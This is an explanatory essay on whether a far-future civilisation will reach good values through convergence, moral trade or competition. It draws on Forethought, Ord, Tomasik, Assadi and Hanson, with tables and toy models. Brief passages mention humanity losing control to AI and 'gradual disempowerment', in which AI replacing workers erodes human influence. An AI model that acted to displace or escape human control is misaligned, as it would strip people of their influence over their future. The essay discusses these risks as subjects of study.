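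Variation between countries grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. It rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

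Different countries took part in different waves, so the trend could have come from the changing sample. Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values in these countries were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s. The 2000s and 2010s did not differ significantly from each other, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

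The role of wealth is harder to interpret. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, which fits the convergence view. But in Europe higher incomes were associated with more distinctive values, and Jackson and Medvedev found no clear link between the two in Asia or Africa. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. The association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale.

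As Canada and Hong Kong grew richer, their values moved further apart on one question and closer together on another. Income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half even though both places became more accepting. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, which nearly closed the gap.

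If Hong Kong is following Canada more slowly, the first gap will eventually close too, because Canada's score cannot go above 1. But average support for these liberal values has stayed roughly flat across Asia and Africa, so many countries show no sign of following. This counts against Huemer's claim that liberalisation reaches nearly everywhere, at least on questions of sex and family since 1981. It does not affect his strongest examples, such as slavery.

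Forethought cautions that nobody there has vetted the study, and that the result of any such exercise depends on which values researchers choose and how they weight them. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in divergence within countries, as opposed to between them. In the American National Election Studies, Americans became more polarised on political issues between 1988 and 2024, largely because like-minded groups moved apart between 2008 and 2020. The next wave of the World Values Survey, covering 2024 to 2026, should show whether the worldwide trend has resumed.

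The surveys are good evidence that growth and contact between cultures don't automatically bring agreement. But we can infer little from them about a civilisation whose decision-makers are millions or billions of times richer than people today, as Forethought imagines, because no country has come anywhere near that level of wealth. The survey questions are also about divorce and child-rearing, and people who agree about both might still want to use a galaxy in entirely different ways.

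### What people do with more than they need

Defenders of the convergence view can reply that past growth has been too small to show the main effect of wealth. Most people want things both for themselves and for others. The more they spend on themselves, the less each further purchase benefits them, but treating a second sick child does as much good as treating the first. Once people are rich enough, they can therefore be expected to spend nearly all of any further income on others.

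The argument is easy to state precisely. Suppose a woman divides her annual income between s dollars for herself and a dollars for altruistic purposes, and that her utility is

U = k ln s + a

The logarithm means that each doubling of her own consumption gives her the same benefit. Every dollar she gives to others is worth the same to her. If she already spends s on herself, an extra dollar for herself is worth k/s, and an extra dollar for others is worth 1. She will therefore spend her income on herself until s reaches k, and give away anything beyond that. The altruistic share of her spending is zero below an income of k and 1 − k/income above it.

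If k is $1 million and she spends $50,000 a year on herself, she values another dollar of her own consumption 20 times as much as a dollar for others, so her altruism is fairly weak.

| Annual income | Spent on herself | Given to others | Altruistic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $1 million | $1 million | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $49 million | 98% |
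| $50 billion | $1 million | $49.999 billion | 99.998% |

The person in the last row is a million times richer than the person in the first. Someone ten times as selfish would still give away 99.98% at that level of wealth, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on how generous people are.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that only altruistic wants are linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in their Forethought essay that a selfish person could consistently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to his own image. He might also want larger works of art than his rival has, a competition with no natural end. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short account of the same argument, gives the example of a person who collects galaxies like stamps.

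Suppose the woman in the table also enjoys collecting galaxies, and each dollar she spends on them is always worth 1.01 to her. She will spend her whole surplus on galaxies, and the altruistic share will be zero at every level of income. A one per cent difference between two linear wants determines where almost all the money goes. So the abundance argument gives good reason to think the wants that fade most slowly will come to dominate spending, but those wants could be selfish, ideological or kind.

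New technology could also make selfish spending more rewarding. Nobody could buy a smartphone in 1990, and a richer civilisation will presumably invent many more things that people want for themselves. This would raise k in the formula, and if k grew as fast as income, the altruistic share would never rise.

As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare billionaires' giving with the return on their wealth. They put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. Billionaires give roughly $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or about 6% of that return. Forethought derives the giving figure from an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, assuming that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, gave in proportion.

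The simple model can produce this 6%, but it then implies that giving rises sharply among the very rich. A person with a fortune of $1 billion who earns $50 million a year and gives away $3 million would have a k of $47 million. Someone with $100 billion, the same rate of return and the same k would give away 99% of her returns. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on billionaires, who according to Forethought give barely a larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does.

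But billionaires save most of what they earn. Forethought guesses that philanthropy makes up 20–50% of their spending, and they may later give away much of their savings. The 6% is therefore only weak evidence against the abundance argument, and the 20–50% arguably supports it.

Technology might also make it easier for people who care only slightly about others to treat them well. Ben West, in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017), suggests that people are generally lazy rather than evil, so they allow suffering only when it saves them effort. As technology improves, he thinks, the most efficient ways to do things will probably not involve suffering. Cheap meat grown without animals would be an example. If West is right, the future could contain much less suffering even if nobody's values changed, but it could still fall far short of the best use of a galaxy.

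Generous people may also disagree about what to do with their money. One may want to create as many happy people as possible, and another may want to convert everyone to what they believe is the true religion. Crawford (2024) makes a similar point in *Should we expect the future to be good?* about the idea that patient people will gain influence over time, noting that fanatics also care about the distant future.

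### Wanting whatever is good

MacAskill reports in Forethought's summary that he has talked to a surprising number of people, some of them anti-realists, who expect so much convergence that they would be hopeful even if one person ruled the world. They think the ruler would reflect, work out what makes a future valuable and then bring it about.

For this to happen, the ruler would need an unusual motive. Philosophers distinguish wanting something that happens to be good from wanting whatever is good. In Forethought's example, Alice might want to help the poor and carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might help the poor because she believes it is best, and be willing to change her plans if she learned she was wrong. Moral discoveries will reliably change what she does only if she has the second motive. Some philosophers find that motive unattractive, even fetishistic,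 but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if very good futures are rare, people are unlikely to reach one unless some of them are trying to find out what is best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people have this motive now. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Similarly, if you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you would no longer think their interests deserved special weight, you would probably still buy it. Better advice may not help much either, because an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may not persuade you today. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

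Their main argument against convergence treats moral realism and anti-realism separately. If realism is true, people who reason well may come to believe the same things, but they may not like what they find, because the truth could be strange or even alien to beings with our desires. Some realists hold that moral beliefs necessarily motivate, in which case people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other realists think a person can sincerely believe she ought to give without wanting to. If so, everyone could agree about what is right and still not act on it.

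If anti-realism is true, a person's own reflection determines what matters to her, so the answer is less likely to repel her. But there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same answer. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. People who also value knowledge or nature would have to agree on how much of one is worth how much of another. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters", and the method of reflection has them too. People may differ over how much to trust their first intuitions, how much they value simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from their present selves.

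Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who set off from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 2.8 kilometres apart after a hundred miles. In a more careful version in Forethought's notes, the walkers wander at random, and the expected distance between them keeps growing, but more slowly, with the square root of time.

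### A pull towards the truth

The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back, which a realist need not accept. If good arguments favour the correct view, people who reflect are more like walkers climbing a hill in fog, who can feel which way the ground slopes. Suppose that after each random step, a walker also moves 1% of the remaining distance towards the summit. The distance between these walkers soon stops growing, and it no longer matters where they began. After 10,000 steps, walkers without this pull will typically be 14 times as far apart as walkers with it, and after a million steps, 141 times.

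Even a weak pull toward shared values outweighs random drift if people reflect for long enough. But their values still differ somewhat, and if only a narrow range of futures is very good, even those differences might be too large.

Realists can also question whether the moral truth would seem alien. If Huemer is right that people have been discovering moral truths for centuries, those truths did not stay alien to the people who inherited them. A slave trader in 1700 might have found modern views about race absurd, but most people who grew up with those views find it easy to care about them. People may therefore come to care about moral truths if their views change in small enough steps. This reply is strongest if nothing fixes society's goals before those steps are complete, and it still relies on the disputed claim that past changes were discoveries.

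The idea Moorhouse and MacAskill take most seriously is that someone who has a wonderful experience is directly aware that it is good, much as someone in severe pain can hardly doubt that it hurts. Having the experience would then tend to produce both the belief that it is good and the desire for more of it. Beings who began with quite different values could come to agree after trying enough experiences, and self-interest alone might lead them to that agreement.

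They see some merit in this but are not confident of it. Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy seem to have no single quality in common. People also value some experiences they find unpleasant, such as hard exercise. And the best experiences might be available only to minds very unlike ours, and as inaccessible to us as human experience is to a bat.

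If knowledge and wealth do bring values together, they should do so for more than one species. Many people hope that humans would agree with each other after reflection, even though aliens or AI systems would not. Forethought finds this position less plausible than it looks, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same few futures out of such a large range. Agreement that specific would have to come from something in the arguments or the experiences themselves, which would presumably influence aliens too.

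## Why more options may let rival goals be met at once

On the compromise view, most people can get what they want without agreeing. If one family in a village wants to plough a field and another wants to leave it wild, both can be satisfied if the village has two fields, but not if it has only one. A civilisation with 20 billion galaxies in reach could accommodate much larger differences.

### Trading on moral differences

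In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither has changed their mind about what matters, but both think the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in moral views.

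People can trade even when their goals are directly opposed. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will value the two donations together as much as $500 for their own campaign. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

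In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies the idea to a struggle over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. In his example, each group has a 50% chance of taking control and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

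Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals. They would choose the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and keep some of every species. The ecologists might consider this about 60% as good as winning. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

The gain comes from the ecologists caring about some animals more than others. If they valued every beetle as much as every elephant, losing 60% of the animals would leave them with 40% of what they value, and the two sides together would have no more than they expected from fighting.

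Tomasik illustrates the possible deals with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 if the welfarists get w. He chooses a point on it using a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect without a deal. With equal power, the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, Tomasik puts the deal at about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. Both still gain, but the stronger side gets much more of what it wants, and Tomasik sees no way to avoid this.

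### Dividing the galaxies

The simplest way to satisfy two groups is to give each its own territory. Forethought imagines that most people want a future that is wonderful by common-sense standards, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other reachable galaxies.

This works well if the majority holds a bounded view and the minority holds a linear one. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each flourishing galaxy closes half the remaining gap to the maximum value possible on the majority's view.

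| Arrangement | Majority's share of its best outcome | Utilitarians' share of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| A winner-takes-all fight at even odds | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| Half the galaxies each | almost 100% | 50% |
| Ten galaxies for the majority, the rest for the utilitarians | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Even a very weak minority could do well from such a deal. If the majority were 99% sure of winning a fight, it would still prefer ten galaxies and 99.9% of its best outcome to fighting. If it were 99.9999% sure, twenty galaxies would persuade it, and the utilitarians would get nearly everything they wanted despite having only one chance in a million of winning.

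*Stratified Utopia*, an essay about this kind of division, assigns the resources near Earth to everyday values such as family, friendship and religion, and distant galaxies to exotic ones. Many everyday values are tied to particular places. A copy of Jerusalem or Mecca in another galaxy would not satisfy a believer. The essay argues for dividing space rather than time, because if everyday values had the first million years and exotic values had the rest, someone would eventually arrive to convert the inhabitants of Earth. It puts the chance of anything like this division at only about 5%, partly because a single set of values might dominate and partly because everyday wants might grow. For example, people who want to be richer than their neighbours may start to compete for distant galaxies too.

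Distance also doesn't help people who care what others do. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft, argues that caring what others do distinguishes moral convictions from ordinary tastes. Someone who loves blueberries benefits when other people prefer raspberries, because that leaves more blueberries for her. But someone with a moral conviction would rather that everyone shared it, so trade is always her second choice. If the deep ecologists filled a galaxy of their own with wild ecosystems, the animal welfarists would think this a catastrophe however far away it was. Any deal between them would have to limit what the ecologists could do there.

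Such limits would be hard to enforce. Tomasik calculates that delegates from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, a region 110 million light years across, would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and news of the decision would take as long to return. Settlers in a distant galaxy could also destroy any inspectors sent to them. He therefore suggests that people divide the universe before the first ships leave, or send the same mixture of groups everywhere so that each can keep the others in check. An agreement made at the start would last only if the settlers' goals stayed the same for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to ensure.

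### One use that serves two views

Rival groups can also look for a hybrid good, a single use of resources that both value. In Forethought's example, hedonists care only about bliss and objective-list theorists care mainly about wisdom, so they agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both, even though the use that is ideal on one view may be nearly worthless on the other.

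Suppose one group values bliss, another values wisdom, and each owns half of the galaxies. Each group values galaxies devoted to its goal in proportion to their number. If the groups act separately, each achieves 50% of its best outcome. Now suppose a galaxy of blissful, wise beings contains 90% as much bliss as a galaxy designed only for bliss, and 90% as much wisdom as one designed only for wisdom. If the groups fill every galaxy with such beings, both achieve 90%. If the combination achieved only 55% on each measure, they would gain little, and below 50% they would do better acting separately.

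A hybrid good can also change the balance of power. Tomasik imagines one party that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. Without a hybrid, the staple-makers could expect a third of the resources. But if they have a design for staples with room for paperclips inside, they can offer to include the paperclips in exchange for a larger share. As an invented example, suppose a staple factory can also produce half as many paperclips as a paperclip factory without making fewer staples. If the parties split the factories equally, the staple-makers get 50% of their best outcome instead of 33%, and the paperclip-makers get 75% instead of 67%.

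These gains are limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains that a hybrid good can at most double the value that two equal groups with linear views obtain, because each could already achieve half of its best outcome alone. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups to find something nearly ideal for all of them.

A party with a linear view doesn't mind risk, so it values two-thirds of the galaxies exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of getting them all. Two such parties may gain nothing if their aims exclude each other, but they can gain from a swap if they need different materials. In Tomasik's example, one party needs planets with iron and carbon to make steel, and the other needs stars to power simulated minds. If each owns half the planets and half the stars, and gets 90% of its value from its favourite resource, a complete swap raises both from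 50% to 90% of the value they would get from owning everything.

Some parties would even prefer fighting to sharing. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her a quarter of the greatest possible value, while a coin toss for all of it would give her half on average.

People whose values are nearly the same may have the least to gain from trading with each other. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Claudia can probably trade usefully with either of them. Annie and Bob want the same resources for the same kind of purpose, and both think that nobody can worship two gods at once. Hedonists who disagree about which experience is best could be in the same position. So values could become more similar but harder to reconcile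 if more people came to want as many galaxies as possible for slightly different purposes.

How much this matters depends on the share of resources that people with good values would own before any trade. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about 1% of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. If the linear groups divided the galaxies in proportion to their numbers and gained nothing from trade, the altruists would achieve only about 1% of their best outcome.

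### Goods that everyone values a little

A large population could escape the twofold limit if its members shared some values. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each most wants to fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values. All of them also value flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy.

Imag

ine that a million people each own a galaxy. Each of them values a galaxy filled with copies of themselves at 1,000 units, and any galaxy of flourishing people at 1 unit. If they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves, each gets 1,000 units. If they all create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets 1,000,000. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they are all rather selfish. Forethought follows the researcher Paul Christiano in calling such a civilisation a "moral public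 good", because everyone who values it benefits, whether or not they helped to create it.

But any owner who went back to simulating herself would gain 1,000 units and lose 1. If they all reasoned like this, nobody would fund the civilisations. Governments solve similar problems today by taxing people. Forethought had hoped that a more advanced society could use voluntary contracts instead, but found it surprisingly hard to stop people free-riding. Free-riders might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to pay for it.

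Forethought also considers people who treat their own choices as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. Such a person can't expect others to pay while she free-rides, because if she keeps her money, they probably will too. This solution to free-riding relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and requires that a great many similar minds exist.

The thousandfold gain also depends on what people want and how they spend. If people always spend a fixed share of their resources on each kind of good, which fits much of their present behaviour, then coordination won't lead them to spend more on shared goods. What everyone values a little could also be worthless or even cruel.

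### Threats

Greater power also lets people do more harm, and some of them could gain by threatening it. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Forethought points out that Alice could commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, which he wouldn't think after an ordinary trade.

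Alice can gain from her threat without carrying it out. In Tomasik's example with equal power, each side expects 50 if negotiations fail. Suppose the ecologists could lower the welfarists' expected outcome without a deal to 20, while their own stayed at 50. Nash's rule would then give the welfarists about 48 instead of 61, and the ecologists about 77 instead of 63. The welfarists would end up with less than the 50 they expected from a fight before the threat.

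The growth in options that makes compromise easier also makes threats more dangerous, because a party that could create a billion minds could threaten to make a billion minds suffer. Even friendly moral trade can create a mild version of this problem. Ord observes that a man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat hoping someone will pay him to stop.

If people bind themselves to their threats and some victims refuse to give in, some of the threats will be carried out. Suppose 1% of resources go to carrying out threats and the other 99% go to ideal uses. The value of the outcome then depends on how bad a galaxy used for deliberate harm is compared with how good an ideal galaxy is.

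| Badness of a harmful galaxy, relative to the goodness of an ideal one | Total value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 | 0% |
| 1,000 | −901% |

Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could therefore think that a few threats that were carried out had ruined an otherwise ideal universe. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally could think the same if they believe intense suffering takes fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it.

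People with bounded views could lose just as much if they count goods and bads separately. Suppose the total of all bads approaches a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, and each harmful galaxy closes half the remaining distance to that floor. Ten such galaxies would cancel 99.9% of the value of the other 20 billion.

Forethought thinks people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. But its researchers have not studied the problem in depth, and there is little public work on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They are also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably stopped extortion, or whether it would last. Without one, people with good values might lose most of their resources simply because they were less willing to make threats.

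### Who bargains, and when

Moral trade can help only those views whose supporters have something to offer. If a small group holds power, it may include no one who supports the best moral views. A majority could also outlaw what a minority values most. Forethought compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy. Voters who found happiness machines slightly distasteful could likewise ban them, even in galaxies they would never visit. The hedonists would lose almost everything, although they would have paid the majority far more than enough to make up for its distaste.

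The timing of a bargain also matters. A woman who can't yet afford a comfortable life might gladly give up her claim to a million galaxies to get that life. Once she is rich, her only remaining wants may be linear ones, such as collecting galaxies, and altruists could no longer get her claim for so little. But a very early bargain would commit people before they had thought much about what they wanted.

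### Making deals that hold

Moral trades happen. In 1987, as Pelc recounts, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect areas of the Amazon. Governments and charities have since made more than 140 similar deals. But Ord finds strikingly little such trade in the economy as a whole. In 2012 the website Repledge offered to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before arranging any swaps, apparently because of doubts about election law.

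Pelc asked 4,300 Americans about such swaps before the 2024 presidential election, and large majorities were open to them, even on abortion. These answers were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what people would really do. People with stronger views, whose disagreements matter most, were also less willing to trade. Respondents worried most that the other side would not keep its word, and next about treating their beliefs as something to trade.

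Ord divides the problem of trust into two parts. Victoria needs to know that Paul has really stopped eating meat, and that he would not have stopped anyway. Regular checks, or a deposit that Paul forfeits if he cheats, can help show that he keeps his promise. But contract law can do little to establish what he would have done without the deal, so Ord thinks such trades work best over short periods and between people who know each other's character. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI will make contracts unbreakable and negotiation very easy.

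MacAskill now thinks that compromise is the most likely route to a near-best future. Partly because of these arguments, he raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. This excludes the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

Compromise would do much better than that only if people with good values had enough power to bargain, their rivals wanted different resources or shared some of their aims, and everyone was protected from threats. Forethought proposes spreading power widely, so that more views are represented and more people can help fund the goods they all value. It also favors governments that can tax people for goods they vote for, rather than millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute. Because some views would be satisfied with a tiny fraction of all resources, Forethought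 recommends giving them that fraction, whatever their bargaining power.

These proposals partly conflict. Spreading power gives more groups a voice, but it could also give more of them the means to make threats. A government strong enough to collect the taxes and stop the threats could also enforce the majority's bans.

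## Why competition may decide, whatever people want

On the selection view, competition may leave nobody able to choose among the futures that technology allows. Hopes for reflection and compromise both depend on somebody having that choice, and a bargain lasts only while the people who made it have the power to keep it. Groups that spend their resources on art, justice or wild places have less left for growth, so groups that spend only on growth may displace them. The world could then become something that neither kind of group wanted.

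The difference in growth can be tiny. Suppose two groups each own half of the world's wealth. One group's wealth grows by 3.0% a year. The other group spends slightly more on things it enjoys, so its wealth grows by only 2.9%.

| Years | Slower group's share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 27.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% |

After 1,000 years, the slower group is about 2.6 trillion times richer than when it started, and if it holds a bounded view it may have nearly everything it wants. But it loses influence, which matters if the faster group can outbid it, outvote it or attack it.

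The scenario in the last row could not happen. If energy use rose in proportion to wealth, growth of 3% a year from the 2025 level would require the Sun's whole output after about 1,040 years, and the light of every star in the affectable universe after about 2,600 years. No ship could have travelled more than 2,600 light years by then. Compound growth therefore has to end, and any competition that continues will be over territory or a fixed stock of resources.

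### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, as well as competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election.

Assadi's historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond has called the change humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody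 decided on it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across a continent, and a band that refused to farm would only have lost its land to one that did.

The example shows that competition can override what people want for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that the result will be bad, since farming eventually led to societies with vaccines and long lives. Assadi himself notes that the present world contains many good things and came largely from evolutionary processes.

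Competition could have permanent effects in two ways. If technology stops advancing, whichever practices are most competitive at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what people value, so that even if a later generation gained full control of its future, it would be guided by values that competition had shaped. Assadi gives the example of digital minds, which would run on computers and which employers could copy and edit. If employers kept copying the best workers, later minds might be more devoted to their jobs, or more afraid of doing them badly. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), one of the few extended treatments of such futures, raises an extreme case in which digital minds are no longer conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

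People could also lose influence while keeping their values. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers and citizens, so replacing those people with AI could weaken human influence even if no AI seized power.

People can have influence without working. Pensioners vote, and shareholders receive dividends. But a company that pays dividends to human owners has less to reinvest than one that pays nobody, which puts it in the same position as the group growing at 2.9%. Taxing every company to support people would remove this disadvantage if no company could escape the tax. Assadi also sees AI as a possible remedy, because AI systems with stable goals could enforce rules that people had chosen. So whether humans keep their influence depends less on having jobs than on whether anyone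 can restrain the competition.

The modern world gives some reason to doubt that competition is so powerful. Many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear energy is generally safer, and they don't disappear as a result. Religions and constitutions have kept their distinctive features for centuries. Assadi accepts all this but thinks the present may be unusual. People now live far above subsistence, so they can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. They may lose that freedom if wealth stops growing and population keeps rising. Technology has also changed so quickly that selection has had little time to work. A custom that is a handicap in an age of steam may be harmless in an age of electricity. If technology stopped changing, even a small handicap would have time to matter.

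### Three ways to escape

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

A world government could ban profitable practices that nobody wants to see spread. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, calls a world with one decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". He thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. States might form such a government voluntarily, or one state might conquer the others after a burst of growth. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and imagines a similar burst taking a country from 15% to 95%. The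 95% figure is a bit generous, because Britain's economy grew about 17 times relative to the rest of the world, and the same multiple would take a country from 15% to about three-quarters.

Even then, a world government would have to last. If it dissolved after a million years, competition could shape everything that followed. A bad world government might be hard to remove, because with no rivals it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind.

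Independent parties sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler to make them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. States have a harder problem because concessions can change the balance of power. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. The weaker country may still refuse to hand over 60% of the disputed land to avoid the war, because the stronger one could then use it to demand the rest.

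Technology might help states trust each other. Governments could put large deposits in escrow and forfeit them if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the machines. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write software for nuclear inspectors that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program could register an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi thinks it premature to assume that future technology will help openness more than deception.

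A group with a strong enough defensive advantage could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken most of the good land on the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The distances between stars might similarly protect future settlers.

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

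P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no figures of his own. If the three probabilities were, say, 60%, 70% and 50%, the chance would be at least 21%. Adding a 10% chance that humanity will die out or lose control to AI first would lower that minimum to about 19%. It is a minimum because a world government, for instance, might exist and still fail to control competition.

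Assadi concludes that people need very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. The formula requires a little less confidence than that suggests. Someone who thinks each condition has an 80% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of only 0.8%. But 80% is high for the second condition, because a world that could not form a government would probably find other forms of coordination hard too. The formula also assumes that unrestrained competition would produce an outcome almost nobody wanted. If competition favoured things people like, the true probability could be lower than the bound.

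The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition will permanently destroy most of the future's potential. An evolutionary future counts as value erosion if it is far worse than the best that people could have achieved, even if it is better than nothing. Assadi thinks this is plausible, since the traits that help a group spread are not the same as those that make its existence worthwhile. He is less sure that anyone can prevent it. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop value erosion is less likely to succeed.

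### The race to settle space

Space could make competition harder to control, because a government cannot easily reach settlers who are moving away from it at close to the speed of light. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) built an economic model of what would happen if nobody controlled the settlers. In the model, a small craft, or "seed", lands at a star and builds a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so each star goes to whoever arrives first.

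A made-up example shows how the selection works. Suppose each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, taking 20 years, and one seed in 1,024 survives. A colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year. Three kinds of settlers set out from the same place. Racers launch as soon as they can expect one seed to survive. Artists do the same but first spend half of what they have on art. Builders develop each star for 20 years before launching.

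| Settlers | Years at each star | Seeds launched | Expected survivors | Distance from home after 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers | 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 400 light years |
| Artists | 11 | 1,024 | 1 | 387 light years |
| Builders | 20 | about 1 million | 1,024 | 300 light years |

The builders have by far the most descendants per colony, but at the frontier they keep arriving at stars that racers have already taken. The artists lose too, though they are only 3% slower than the racers. Colonies double their wealth so quickly that giving up half of it delays the artists by just one year, but by the time the racers have gone a million light years, the artists are 32,000 light years behind.

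Hanson's general condition is that settlers at the frontier maximise x/T, the distance they cover per generation divided by the time it takes, subject to

R / (C × A) ≥ 1

Here R is the colony's resources at launch, C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive. At the highest sustainable speed, the left side equals 1. If more than one seed survived on average, a colony could get ahead of the others by launching earlier or flying faster and accepting fewer survivors. So nearly everything a frontier colony produces goes into seeds that die on the way.

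In Hanson's model, settlers may begin with many different goals, but those who put anything ahead of speed fall behind, until the frontier contains only people who act as if speed were all that mattered. Nobody has to want this outcome. Settlers who fall behind through bad luck keep their ancestors' values and hurry after the frontier. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The settlers would use up the resources that support fast growth but might leave others, such as most starlight, almost untouched.

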